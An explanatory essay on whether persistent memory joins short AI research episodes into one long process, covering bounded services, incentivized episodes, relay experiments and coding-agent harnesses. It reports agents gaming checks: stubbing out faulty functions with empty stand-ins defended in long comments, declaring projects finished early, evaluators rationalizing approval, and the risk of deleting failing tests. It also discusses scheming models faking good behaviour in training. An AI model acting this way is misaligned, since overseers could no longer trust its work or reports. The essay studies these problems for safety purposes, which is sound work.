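# Persistent memory and shared state: when short AI research episodes add up to one long process

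## Episodes, memory and the two horizons

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, reads text and produces more text. People who use these models for research usually run them in bounded episodes. In each episode, someone starts the system fresh on a task, and it reads files, writes code and runs experiments for a while, then stops. Some proposals for safer AI research depend on keeping episodes short, so that no system works towards anything for weeks on end. But research systems also write things down, and in later episodes they can read what they wrote in earlier ones. Anything passed between episodes this way is persistent memory, and with enough of it, a string of short episodes may behave like one long one.

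### Where state can persist

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually freeze the weights after training and then release the model. Anything else the model uses must fit in its context window, a limited amount of text that holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any loaded files. Such a model is stateless. A run doesn't change the weights, and the next run starts with an empty context window. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the surrounding software resends the transcript with each new message.

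Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), describe the same property in terms of behaviour. A frozen system's probability of giving a particular output to a given input doesn't change over time or between users. They distinguish three levels of departure from this property. At the first, information accumulates over the turns of a session and is lost when it ends. At the second, the system writes to an external store that later sessions can access, but its weights don't change. At the third, experience after release changes the weights. The first two are already widely used, and the third is still a research topic.

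For following a research project from run to run, a finer list is handier.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions, conversation and results of the current run | Until the run ends; compaction, which replaces a nearly full window with a summary, lets a run go on for longer |
| Text memory | Notes, summaries, lab notebooks, standing instructions | Until somebody deletes it |
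| Vector memory | Documents or past experience as arrays of numbers, which people cannot read directly | Until somebody deletes it |
| Repository | Code, data, results and the history of changes to them | For the life of the project, often with many agents at work in it |
| Tools | Programs that an earlier run wrote or altered, including the one that calls the model | As long as they stay installed |
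| Weights | What the model has learned in training | Until the next update |

Some of these are easier to control than others. Anyone can read a notebook and discard it. A repository is harder because the code itself can hold a lesson. If an agent misreads a confusing function and then rewrites it more clearly, it keeps the next agent from making the same mistake, even if it leaves no notes. A handoff is the set of notes, code and task lists that one episode deliberately leaves for the next. Shared state is a store that several agents read or change.

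### Bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes at length how advanced AI could come in bounded pieces. Drexler proposed thinking in terms of services, whereas writers on the subject had mostly pictured superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. A service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The discussion forum LessWrong, in its entry *AI Services (CAIS)*, contrasts this with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system receives a text, produces a translation, and the task ends. The system may have considerable knowledge of history and chemistry, since that improves translation, and still do nothing except translate.

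He applied the same reasoning to AI research. In his account, it breaks down into loosely coupled tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. None of them requires an agent that is good at everything. Building a system that translates well, with given machines and in an acceptable time, is another bounded task, and so is building the system that builds translation systems. AI can speed up AI research, and the resulting tools can speed it up again, without any one system rewriting itself or running indefinitely. The improvement happens across the whole collection of tasks, as it does in a human research community.

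Short tasks looked safer to Drexler chiefly because they give a system no reason to seek survival or resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving their own abilities. Drexler pointed out that this argument applies only to agents whose goals concern the future. A system that has to return one translated sentence gains nothing from existing next month, and any effort it spent on survival would waste time and computing power. Developers can measure that waste and train it away. In a summary with the same title as Drexler's report, Rohin Shah (2019) also concluded that a service with a bounded task will not plan for the long term and so lacks the usual intermediate goals, unless one of them is useful within the bound.

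Drexler treated memory separately, observing that an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. They can keep each released version unchanged and test it at length before anyone uses it. Digital memory is a distinct physical component, so they can also decide what a system retains from one task to the next. Drexler's list of controls includes checkpoint and restart, which means returning a system to an earlier saved state. A fixed copy without memory meets every problem as if it were the first, and he argued that this also makes collusion between systems harder. People outside the research loop can monitor each component's capabilities and what flows between tasks without slowing the loop down.

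He did not think that bounded parts guarantee a well-behaved whole. He warned that coupled services might develop unintended behaviour resembling an agent's, and he saw "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He also expected a large system of services to drift towards preserving itself and acquiring resources as an economy does, through local incentives and without anyone planning it. Much depends on the coupling being loose. Tasks that exchange only finished components are fairly loosely coupled, but tasks that share the contents of a lab notebook, such as hypotheses, half-finished plans and warnings, are coupled much more tightly.

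### Two meanings of "episode"

The goals of a system that learns from reward depend on its training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The calculated direction of each adjustment is the gradient. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in such training, the intuitive episode and the incentivized episode.

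The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time that developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user. Developers give reward at the end of it.

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode, for a model acting at a moment t1, as "the temporal unit after t1 that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing". By definition, training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about consequences beyond the end of that unit. A gradient can depend on a consequence only after the consequence has occurred, which limits how long the episode can be. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no weight update could have depended on anything that happened later. It can also be much shorter.

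A toy case, which Carlsmith credits to Mark Xu, shows how the two can differ. Developers train 1,000 agents to play the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent plays 100 games while an ordinary training algorithm updates it, and the developers then keep the agent that performs best in the hundredth game. Most people would call one game an episode. But if an agent can sacrifice reward in early games to play better in the last one, the final selection favours agents that do so, which creates some pressure across all hundred games. This kind of slower selection process around training is called an outer loop, and its pressure may be far weaker than that of the gradient updates inside it. Carlsmith advises against trusting the label "episode" and recommends studying the details of a training process and running experiments to learn what it actually incentivises.

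Carlsmith admits that the incentivized episode is tricky to define precisely. For example, a supervisor might reward an action today because she predicts that it will make money next year. Carlsmith leaves the predicted profit outside the incentivized episode, since it has not happened yet and cannot have influenced anything, but he notes that developers could use such rewards to train a system to work for distant results while the episodes stay short. One reader who commented on the published text thought the concept confused and some of the conclusions about goals beyond the episode invalid. Even the rough definition gives a usable test, which is whether later events that the model influences now can still affect its weights.

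A short incentivized episode limits the direct pressure from training, but a model may still form goals that extend beyond the episode. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem could naturally acquire the goal "solve this problem", which has no time limit. Carlsmith counters that training works against such a goal whenever it reduces reward. For example, a model that spent its five minutes appealing to the world to solve the problem within a century would score badly. Developers can also offer a model less reward now in exchange for more of what it seeks later, and train against accepting, although a model that understands its situation might decline the offer for strategic reasons. Carlsmith is also unsure how models register time. If a model's natural unit is simulation steps or fragments of text rather than hours, a limit in those units need not correspond to any particular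 length of calendar time, which he counts in favour of expecting goals that outlast the episode.

### How far the work reaches and how far the reward reaches

Suppose a laboratory wants a small image classifier to make fewer errors and gives an AI system twenty one-hour sessions to improve it. In each session, the system starts with an empty context window, reads a shared notebook, works, writes down what it tried and what looks promising, and stops. A grader scores each session separately, based on the improvement made within that hour, and training uses that score to adjust the AI system.

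In session 3 the system notices that many of the labels in the training data are wrong. In session 4 it reads its record of the problem and writes a script that finds the bad labels. It retrains the classifier on cleaned data in session 9, and in session 20 it writes up a result that depends on all of this work. The effective horizon is the length of the longest stretch of work in which later steps build on earlier ones, however many episodes it takes. Here it is eighteen hours, from session 3 to session 20, although no session lasted more than an hour. Wiping the notebook and the files after every session would reduce it to one hour.

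The reward covers a shorter period than the notebook does. Session 4 could have tuned a setting and immediately cut errors by one percentage point. The script gains it nothing in its own hour, but suppose it lets each of the sixteen later sessions cut errors by an extra half point, eight points in all. That creates a cross-episode incentive, meaning that acting now can raise the reward of a later episode, whether or not the learner responds. If training credits each session only with its own score, it strengthens the tuning, and the incentivized episode is one hour long. This depends on credit assignment, the part of training that determines which earlier actions a given reward strengthens or weakens. A developer who gave all twenty sessions credit for the final result would lengthen the incentivized episode to twenty hours without changing the notebook.

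The opposite mismatch is also possible. A system might spend an hour on a forecast for the following June and be scored that June. The work ends after an hour, but the reward depends on what happens months later, so training would favour any action that helps the forecast come true.

The same distinction applies to the reasons for trusting short episodes. For a trained system, Drexler's point about survival and resources depends largely on reward. A notebook by itself doesn't weaken that point, because training doesn't directly push the model to care about the next session as long as nothing after the hour affects the score or the weights. His points about fixed, memory-free copies concern the work, and the notebook does weaken those. Session 12 acts on eleven hours of earlier conclusions, and nobody tested the model together with that text before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues see the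 same gap in evaluation generally. They add that small differences in stored state might grow until nobody can forecast a system's behaviour, as happens with the weather, but they leave it to experiment whether real systems are like that. An overseer who reads the sessions one at a time can also miss a plan or a mistake that is spread over several of them and looks harmless in each.

Neither length settles what the model itself is disposed to do. A disposition to act now for results in later episodes is a cross-episode objective, and a helpful handoff is only weak evidence of one. Session 4 may write its script because the instructions ask for tools that others can use, and it might stop as soon as the instructions changed. Anyone who wants to rely on short episodes in AI research therefore has three things to find out:

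1. Does stored state make a series of bounded episodes act as one extended process?
2. Does training with such memory give a model objectives that reach across episodes?
3. Can research do without an accumulated record?

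## Two relay experiments with short-lived workers

Stored notes join short episodes only if the next worker can carry on from them. Two experiments tested this with workers who were present very briefly and remembered nothing of what came before. In the first, people spent ten minutes each on a programming problem, and most of the relays failed. In the second, each call to a language model made one move in a puzzle that takes more than a million moves, and the calls finished the puzzle without a mistake.

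### Ten minutes on a programming problem

Ought, a research non-profit, ran the human relay from September to November 2018. It was studying factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can solve complex intellectual problems by breaking them into self-contained sub-tasks, and breaking those down again where necessary. A sub-task is self-contained if somebody can complete it without knowing about the larger problem. The idea came from a proposal to build capable AI from many copies of a model that imitates a person working briefly. The model imitates brief work because developers can collect plenty of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few that span ten years. The proposal works only if brief pieces of work add up to something that can compete with longer work.

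The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a working program. One simple puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Ten minutes later a second player, who had seen none of the work, took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player got the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

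The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, and 25 of the relays involved more than five people. The players solved four problems in 48 hours of combined work, or twelve hours per solved problem. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much time relaying adds, because most of the effort went into problems that nobody finished. Problems received an average of only 72 minutes of work, so some relays stopped when a lone programmer might still have been working. Ought didn't run a controlled comparison with solo work, and concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient at this kind of problem.

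The longest relay, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, went through 41 players, or nearly seven hours of turns. They made substantial progress, but the program still had a bug when the last player stopped. It tracked which digits each number had used so far, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. Everything needed to find the bug was in the code, but finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. On an easier problem, Prize Strings, players built quickly on one another's code and reached the right answer.

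Players did the mathematics in the shared document, which often became a mess. One player later recalled opening ten pages that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step and didn't show which ideas were still worth pursuing. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took that player's whole turn. Players began to label entries and cross out dead ends so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying. The player who recalled the ten pages made the most progress when the previous player had left a specific task. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

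### One move per call

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate step for each of those moves. They chose a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and gave it no tools.

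Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, written as three short lists of numbers. The software copied both into the next prompt but left out the model's reasoning.

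A single wrong move ruins the run. If each move goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is (1 − e)^1,048,575. An even chance of finishing requires an e of about ln 2 / 1,048,575, or 6.6 errors in ten million moves. When Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on a sample of moves, it made 2.2 errors per thousand, about 3,300 times too many. At that rate, a run with one call per move would have an even chance of failing by move 315.

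They closed the gap by voting. For each move, the system asks the model again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At the measured error rate, with a lead of three votes required, a wrong answer wins about once in 93 million moves. The chance of a perfect run is then about 99%, compared with below 1% for a lead of two. Each extra vote of lead makes wrong answers win about 450 times less often, so even a much longer puzzle would need only a slightly larger lead.

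The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model kept making the same mistake on the same move, more votes would just confirm it. Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. This is weak evidence, because even independent errors at that rate would be expected to coincide on only about 0.05 of the 10,000 moves. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding any reply that was too long or badly formatted and sampling a new one, since such replies tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

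One move, number 10,241, still took 18 votes before the right answer won. In the wrong replies, the model had misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and moved disk 13 onto a smaller disk. It also wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two candidates.

The run needed over three million calls because each move took at least three votes. Meyerson and colleagues projected a cost of about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made slightly fewer errors but would have cost about $9,400. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle for almost nothing, but they wanted to know how reliable a long chain of model calls could be.

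Each call moved at most one disk, but the effective horizon was the entire puzzle, because the last move depends on every move before it. Meyerson and colleagues see a safety advantage in such small steps, since each call is given only a narrow view of the world and an overseer can audit or sandbox it. That advantage holds here despite the long chain of moves, because anyone can check a move from the current position without knowing the history.

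### State that can and cannot be written down

Both experiments involved long chains of dependent work, so dependence alone doesn't explain the difference. In the puzzle, two players who reach the same position with the same last move should do the same thing next, whatever happened earlier, so the written state is complete. Halfway through a mathematical problem, the notes and code are only part of the state, and the rest is in the head of the person working on it. She may suspect that a formula fails in certain cases, trust one function more than another, and have a vague idea of what to try next. She could write some of this down if she had the time, but other parts are too half-formed to put into words, or she wouldn't think to mention them.

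Meyerson and colleagues also included a plan in the prompt for every puzzle call, whereas Ought's players had to develop their own understanding of the problem. The researchers distinguish insight, which means coming up with a plan, from execution, which means following it. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account from the company whose laboratory led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves creative reasoning for later. Ought's game would have been a closer equivalent if it had given players a finished algorithm to carry out by hand.

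In a preliminary extension, Meyerson and colleagues let the models split up multiplication problems themselves and vote on the proposed splits. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Splitting the problems requires some planning, but the intermediate results are still numbers that fit on a line.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, give a way to measure what a handoff leaves out. Call everything the first worker has seen and thought M, the message to the next worker m, the next worker's own instructions X, and the result that worker has to produce Y. The loss is

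I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X),

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The loss is zero if the message is as useful for the next job as the full history would be. The puzzle's handoff meets that standard as long as the position is correct. A ten-page document may fall short of it despite its length.

A message that omits things can also help, because the next worker has less irrelevant material to deal with. Yu and colleagues propose a model in which a handoff is worthwhile when dropping irrelevant history helps more than losing relevant information hurts, and that loss hurts a more capable worker more. They compared chains of workers that pass on short messages with a system that follows the same sequence of sub-tasks but keeps the full history. Across five benchmarks and three language models, short messages helped when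 they kept nearly everything relevant, especially with weaker models. Messages that lost relevant information helped less or made results worse, especially with stronger models.

### Which of the two research resembles

Research includes both kinds of work. If a laboratory has decided to train its image classifier with twenty different settings and record the error rate for each, a fresh worker needs only the list of settings and the results so far. Noticing that the labels in the training data are wrong is more like the relay. The suspicion may rest on a dozen odd cases that somebody saw while doing other things, none of which would seem worth noting on its own.

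*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well current tasks divide. It describes a task as a network of steps, with a link wherever a later step needs an earlier one. A task divides well where a single link joins two otherwise separate parts, because only one result has to be passed between them. The puzzle divides perfectly by this definition, because each step needs only the one before. The paper compares a single agent with several ways of splitting a task among helpers, including its own method, SAIGE, which hands over work only where it predicts such a single link. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

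| Type of task | Single agent | Three existing splitting methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a code repository from a specification | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

All three existing methods lowered the scores on the two kinds of technical work. Splitting did better on research reports, where helpers can look into different questions separately, but two of the three methods gained less than two points and the third lost points. Results with a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were broadly similar. Yuan and colleagues tested helpers within one task rather than successive episodes, but in both cases a worker starts without the context that another has built up. AI research involves a lot of programming and experimentation, so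 much of it probably resembles the relay more than the puzzle, though literature searches are easier to divide.

A good reply is that Ought's players had poor notes and very little time to read them. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so it would spend far less of its turn reading, and a capable coding model might well have spotted the faulty line that 41 people missed. Notes can improve too. Ought's players did better when they had a definite next step, and the designers of coding agents that restart from a progress file rely on this too. Yu and colleagues also prove that with no limit on message size, a chain of workers can reproduce anything a single agent does by passing on the full history.

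The reply has limits, because even a better reader can't recover an observation that nobody recorded, and the results from Yu and colleagues suggest that better readers lose more from such omissions. The loss is measured against what the same model would do with the full history, so a strong model with poor notes may still outperform a weak one with good notes. Yu and colleagues also point out that a message can contain everything the next worker needs and still omit something that a later one will need. In the classifier project, session 3 might leave out an odd image because session 4 has no use for it, and session 9 might then miss the pattern.

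Better notes also couple the episodes more tightly, which weakens the safety case for keeping them short.

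## Coding agents that restart from a progress file and a repository

Coding agents are language models with software that lets them edit files and run commands. Their developers can decide in advance which files a session reads when it starts and which it updates before it stops, whereas Ought's players had to work out how to keep notes during their ten minutes. Agents that work this way have finished software projects far too large for one context window, though mistakes also pass from session to session through the same files.

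### The first session and the later ones

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such arrangement in detail. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading coding model, couldn't build a working copy of the company's chat website, claude.ai, from a one-line request, even with compaction. The model tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that a lot already worked, and declare the job done.

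In the revised harness, the first session prepares the project for later sessions. It expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it and a field that shows whether it passes. Every feature is initially marked as failing. The session also creates a progress file and a script that starts the application. It makes the first commit, or saved entry, in git, a program that keeps a history of changes to the code.

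Each later session starts with an empty context window and follows a routine:

1. It checks which directory it is in, then reads the progress file and the recent git history.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important unfinished feature.
3. It starts the application and checks the basics. For the chat website, this means opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply in an automated browser. It fixes anything broken before adding more.
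4. It builds the one feature and tests it in the browser as a user would.
5. It changes the feature's status to passing, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

| File | Failure that Anthropic wanted to prevent |
|---|---|
| Feature list | Trying to build everything at once, declaring the project finished early, or counting a feature as complete without testing it properly |
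| Progress file | Leaving the next session to guess what earlier ones did |
| Git history | Leaving behind bugs and undocumented changes; a session can also use it to undo bad code |
| Setup script | Spending each session working out how to run the application |

In each session, the agent may change only the pass field in the feature list, and strongly worded instructions forbid it to remove or edit tests. Otherwise it could make the project look closer to completion by deleting the entries for features it had failed to build. Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, for the list because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than ordinary formatted text.

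The first session and the later ones use the same model, tools and general instructions, and differ only in the opening prompt. In each session, the agent gets all its project-specific information from the files it reads.

In the instructions for a demonstration of this method, *autonomous coding* gives the length of a coding session as 5 to 15 minutes, about the same as a turn in Ought's relay. At one feature per session, 200 features would take 17 to 50 hours. Later features depend on code from early sessions, so the effective horizon is close to the length of the whole project. Unlike most of Ought's players, the agent in each session also has a definite next task and a quick way to check whether the existing program works.

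Anthropic gives no success rates with and without the files, so the evidence is its engineers' experience with web applications. Some bugs still got through; for example, the model couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. The engineers thought some of the lessons would probably carry over to scientific research, but they hadn't tested this. A few months later, *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) explained how to apply similar methods, including persistent memory and automatic checks, to scientific programs.

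### Porting Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes a much larger project. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port all 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, to Rust in 11 days.

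Sumner ran about 50 workflows. Most of them were loops in which one instance of the model did a piece of work, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 instances were working at once. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

The instances shared a lot of state. Before the port began, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. One workflow then traced how long the program needs each piece of data and recorded its conclusions in a table for the other instances. The instances also had the original code and the growing Rust version, which they edited in four working copies of the repository.

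In Bun's Rust rewrite, tools produced the task lists. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and that none of it compiled. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow saved to files, sorted by component and divided among the instances. Later, crash reports and failing tests supplied the tasks. Bun's test suite contained over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so it could check whether the new version behaved like the old one.

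Sumner deliberately gave the reviewers the proposed change without the reasoning behind it, and told them to assume the change was wrong. He thought that an instance that had written code would be biased towards accepting it, as human authors are. One reviewer noticed that a change would free the same memory twice, although it compiled and looked plausible.

Much of Sumner's contribution was to the process. He chose to translate everything at once and to stay close to the original structure. He read the guide and the table himself, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then spent most of his time reading the workflows' output. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the workflow's instructions and left the code to the instances.

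Two minutes into the full run, instances that shared a repository started running git commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, some instances got components to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and added long comments to defend these workarounds. Sumner had to notice the pattern across many sessions to spot the problem. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Part of the project's memory was in his head, so the port is weak evidence of how well the files would have worked without him.

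All the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner merged the code, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. He later counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and then broke, and the team fixed them all. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, examined the released program for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This confirms that the port is in wide use but is little evidence of its quality.

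One regression came from an unfinished handoff. An instance had set the size of a storage block to 64 as a temporary value, where the original used a quarter of the total or 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. The value stayed at 64, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed when real projects reached the new limit. The repository contained the information needed to prevent this, but no session had the job of acting on it.

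The port suited short sessions unusually well because, unlike most research, it had a finished original to copy. The old program determined what each part of the new one should do, and the tests could usually show whether it did. Nearly all of the project's state was written down, as it was for the puzzle in Meyerson and colleagues' experiment.

### Mistakes in the context

A single long session avoids handoffs, but the model's earlier mistakes stay in its input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely.

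In one test, each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

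As in the million-move puzzle, small error rates add up. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without an error, and at 99.9%, about 690. In the experiment, accuracy fell over successive turns. Earlier mistakes did not directly lower the score, because the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

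Either the longer context itself or the errors in it might have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect, so length alone did them little harm. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

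Removing old turns from the context helped considerably, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This worked because the task requires only the latest total, so the older turns contained nothing useful. Asking the model to recheck its earlier work was less effective, partly because the extra text filled the context window sooner.

The effect didn't appear in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training them to answer correctly may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so each turn was already partly a fresh start. Leading coding agents now generally use reasoning models, so the original result may apply to them much less.

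Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is only suggestive, because an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons, such as failing to find a better one.

### Mistakes in the code

A fresh context window removes the record of past mistakes from the model's input, but the effects of those mistakes may remain in the repository. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to code as agents keep adding to it. It has 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend the program it wrote before. It keeps its working directory but not the earlier conversation.

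One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python. Later checkpoints add two languages, a more powerful kind of search, automatic corrections and then three more languages. An agent that builds the first version around Python has to rewrite a lot of it, which it could have avoided by keeping the language-specific parts separate. The specifications describe only how the program should behave, so the agent has to decide how to structure the code without knowing what comes next.

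None of the fifteen models tested solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because each checkpoint includes the tests from all earlier ones, so one old mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. But agents also got worse at the core of each new request, which they met at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of last ones, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Some of the decline in performance may be because later requests were harder.

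Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. One measure, structural erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is roughly the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 12 with 100 lines, which weighs 120, and ten functions of complexity 4 with 25 lines each, which weigh 20 apiece. Erosion is then 120/320, or 37.5%. If later agents keep adding special cases to the big function, the figure rises.

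This measure rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven options with nearly identical code, and the model never moved the repeated part into a separate function. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5% of runs.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 public Python repositories.

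| | Agents' code | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The comparison in the last row is loose because each agent step added a whole new feature to a small program, while each repository step covered the changes between consecutive sampled commits, often in a much larger program.

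Better instructions reduced these problems, but in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, though the share of checkpoints the model passed in full also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the same prompt, GPT 5.4's code improved over time instead of getting worse.

Agents in this benchmark had less to work with than those in Anthropic's harness. They never saw the tests, and their prompt had no instructions to write a progress file or a plan for later sessions. Orlanski and colleagues also didn't test agents that kept the conversation from one checkpoint to the next, so the results show that restarting didn't prevent the decline but can't show whether it caused it. An agent that remembered why it had written a function might have extended it more sensibly, or might have stuck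 to the same bad design.

Bun's port mostly avoided this kind of decay because it kept the old program's structure, which left the instances with thousands of small decisions but few about design. A research project is closer to the benchmark, since nobody can list all the experiments in advance and code written for the first one often has to support the tenth. In the classifier project from earlier, a clumsy data-loading script from session 3 would slow every session that had to change it, however good the notes were.

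### When to start afresh

Anthropic's later experience suggests that the answer depends on the model. In a follow-up post on harnesses for long-running applications, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work too early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. Compaction wasn't enough because it continued the same session with a shortened history. Clearing the context and starting a new session from a handoff file helped, but it made the harness slower and more complicated, used extra tokens (the pieces of text developers pay for), and depended on the handoff file containing enough information for the next session.

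Opus 4.5 showed much less of this behavior, so the engineer who built the next harness dropped the resets and ran one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, he also dropped the rule of one feature at a time. The model then worked coherently for over two hours on a browser-based music program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. These are one engineer's results on a few applications, and he didn't report a comparison of the same build with and without resets.

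He did keep a separate instance to evaluate the work, at least for tasks near the limit of what the model could do. Models tended to praise their own results, and he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the author critical of its own work. In early runs, though, the evaluator found real problems and then rationalized approving the work anyway. Sumner's reviewers were separated more strictly from the author, since they saw only the proposed change. A fresh start is useful in review because a reviewer is supposed to judge the result without relying on the author's reasons.

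For the work itself, a fresh start with good files is better when the old context is doing harm and the files contain nearly everything the next session needs. The harm can come from accumulated errors, as in the adding task, or from a habit like Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early. The files are most likely to be sufficient when the work divides into tasks with reliable tests, as in the copy of claude.ai and the port of Bun. Good files are worth having in any case if a project is too big for any context window, because some handoff is then unavoidable.

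One long context is better than restarting when the model stays reliable throughout it and has learned a lot that would be hard to write down, as often happens when debugging an experiment. Compaction can lose this knowledge just as a progress file can, so the advantage is greatest while the work still fits in the context window.

Neither choice repairs bad code in the repository. Someone has to rewrite it or go back to an earlier commit, and both are easier with a good commit history.

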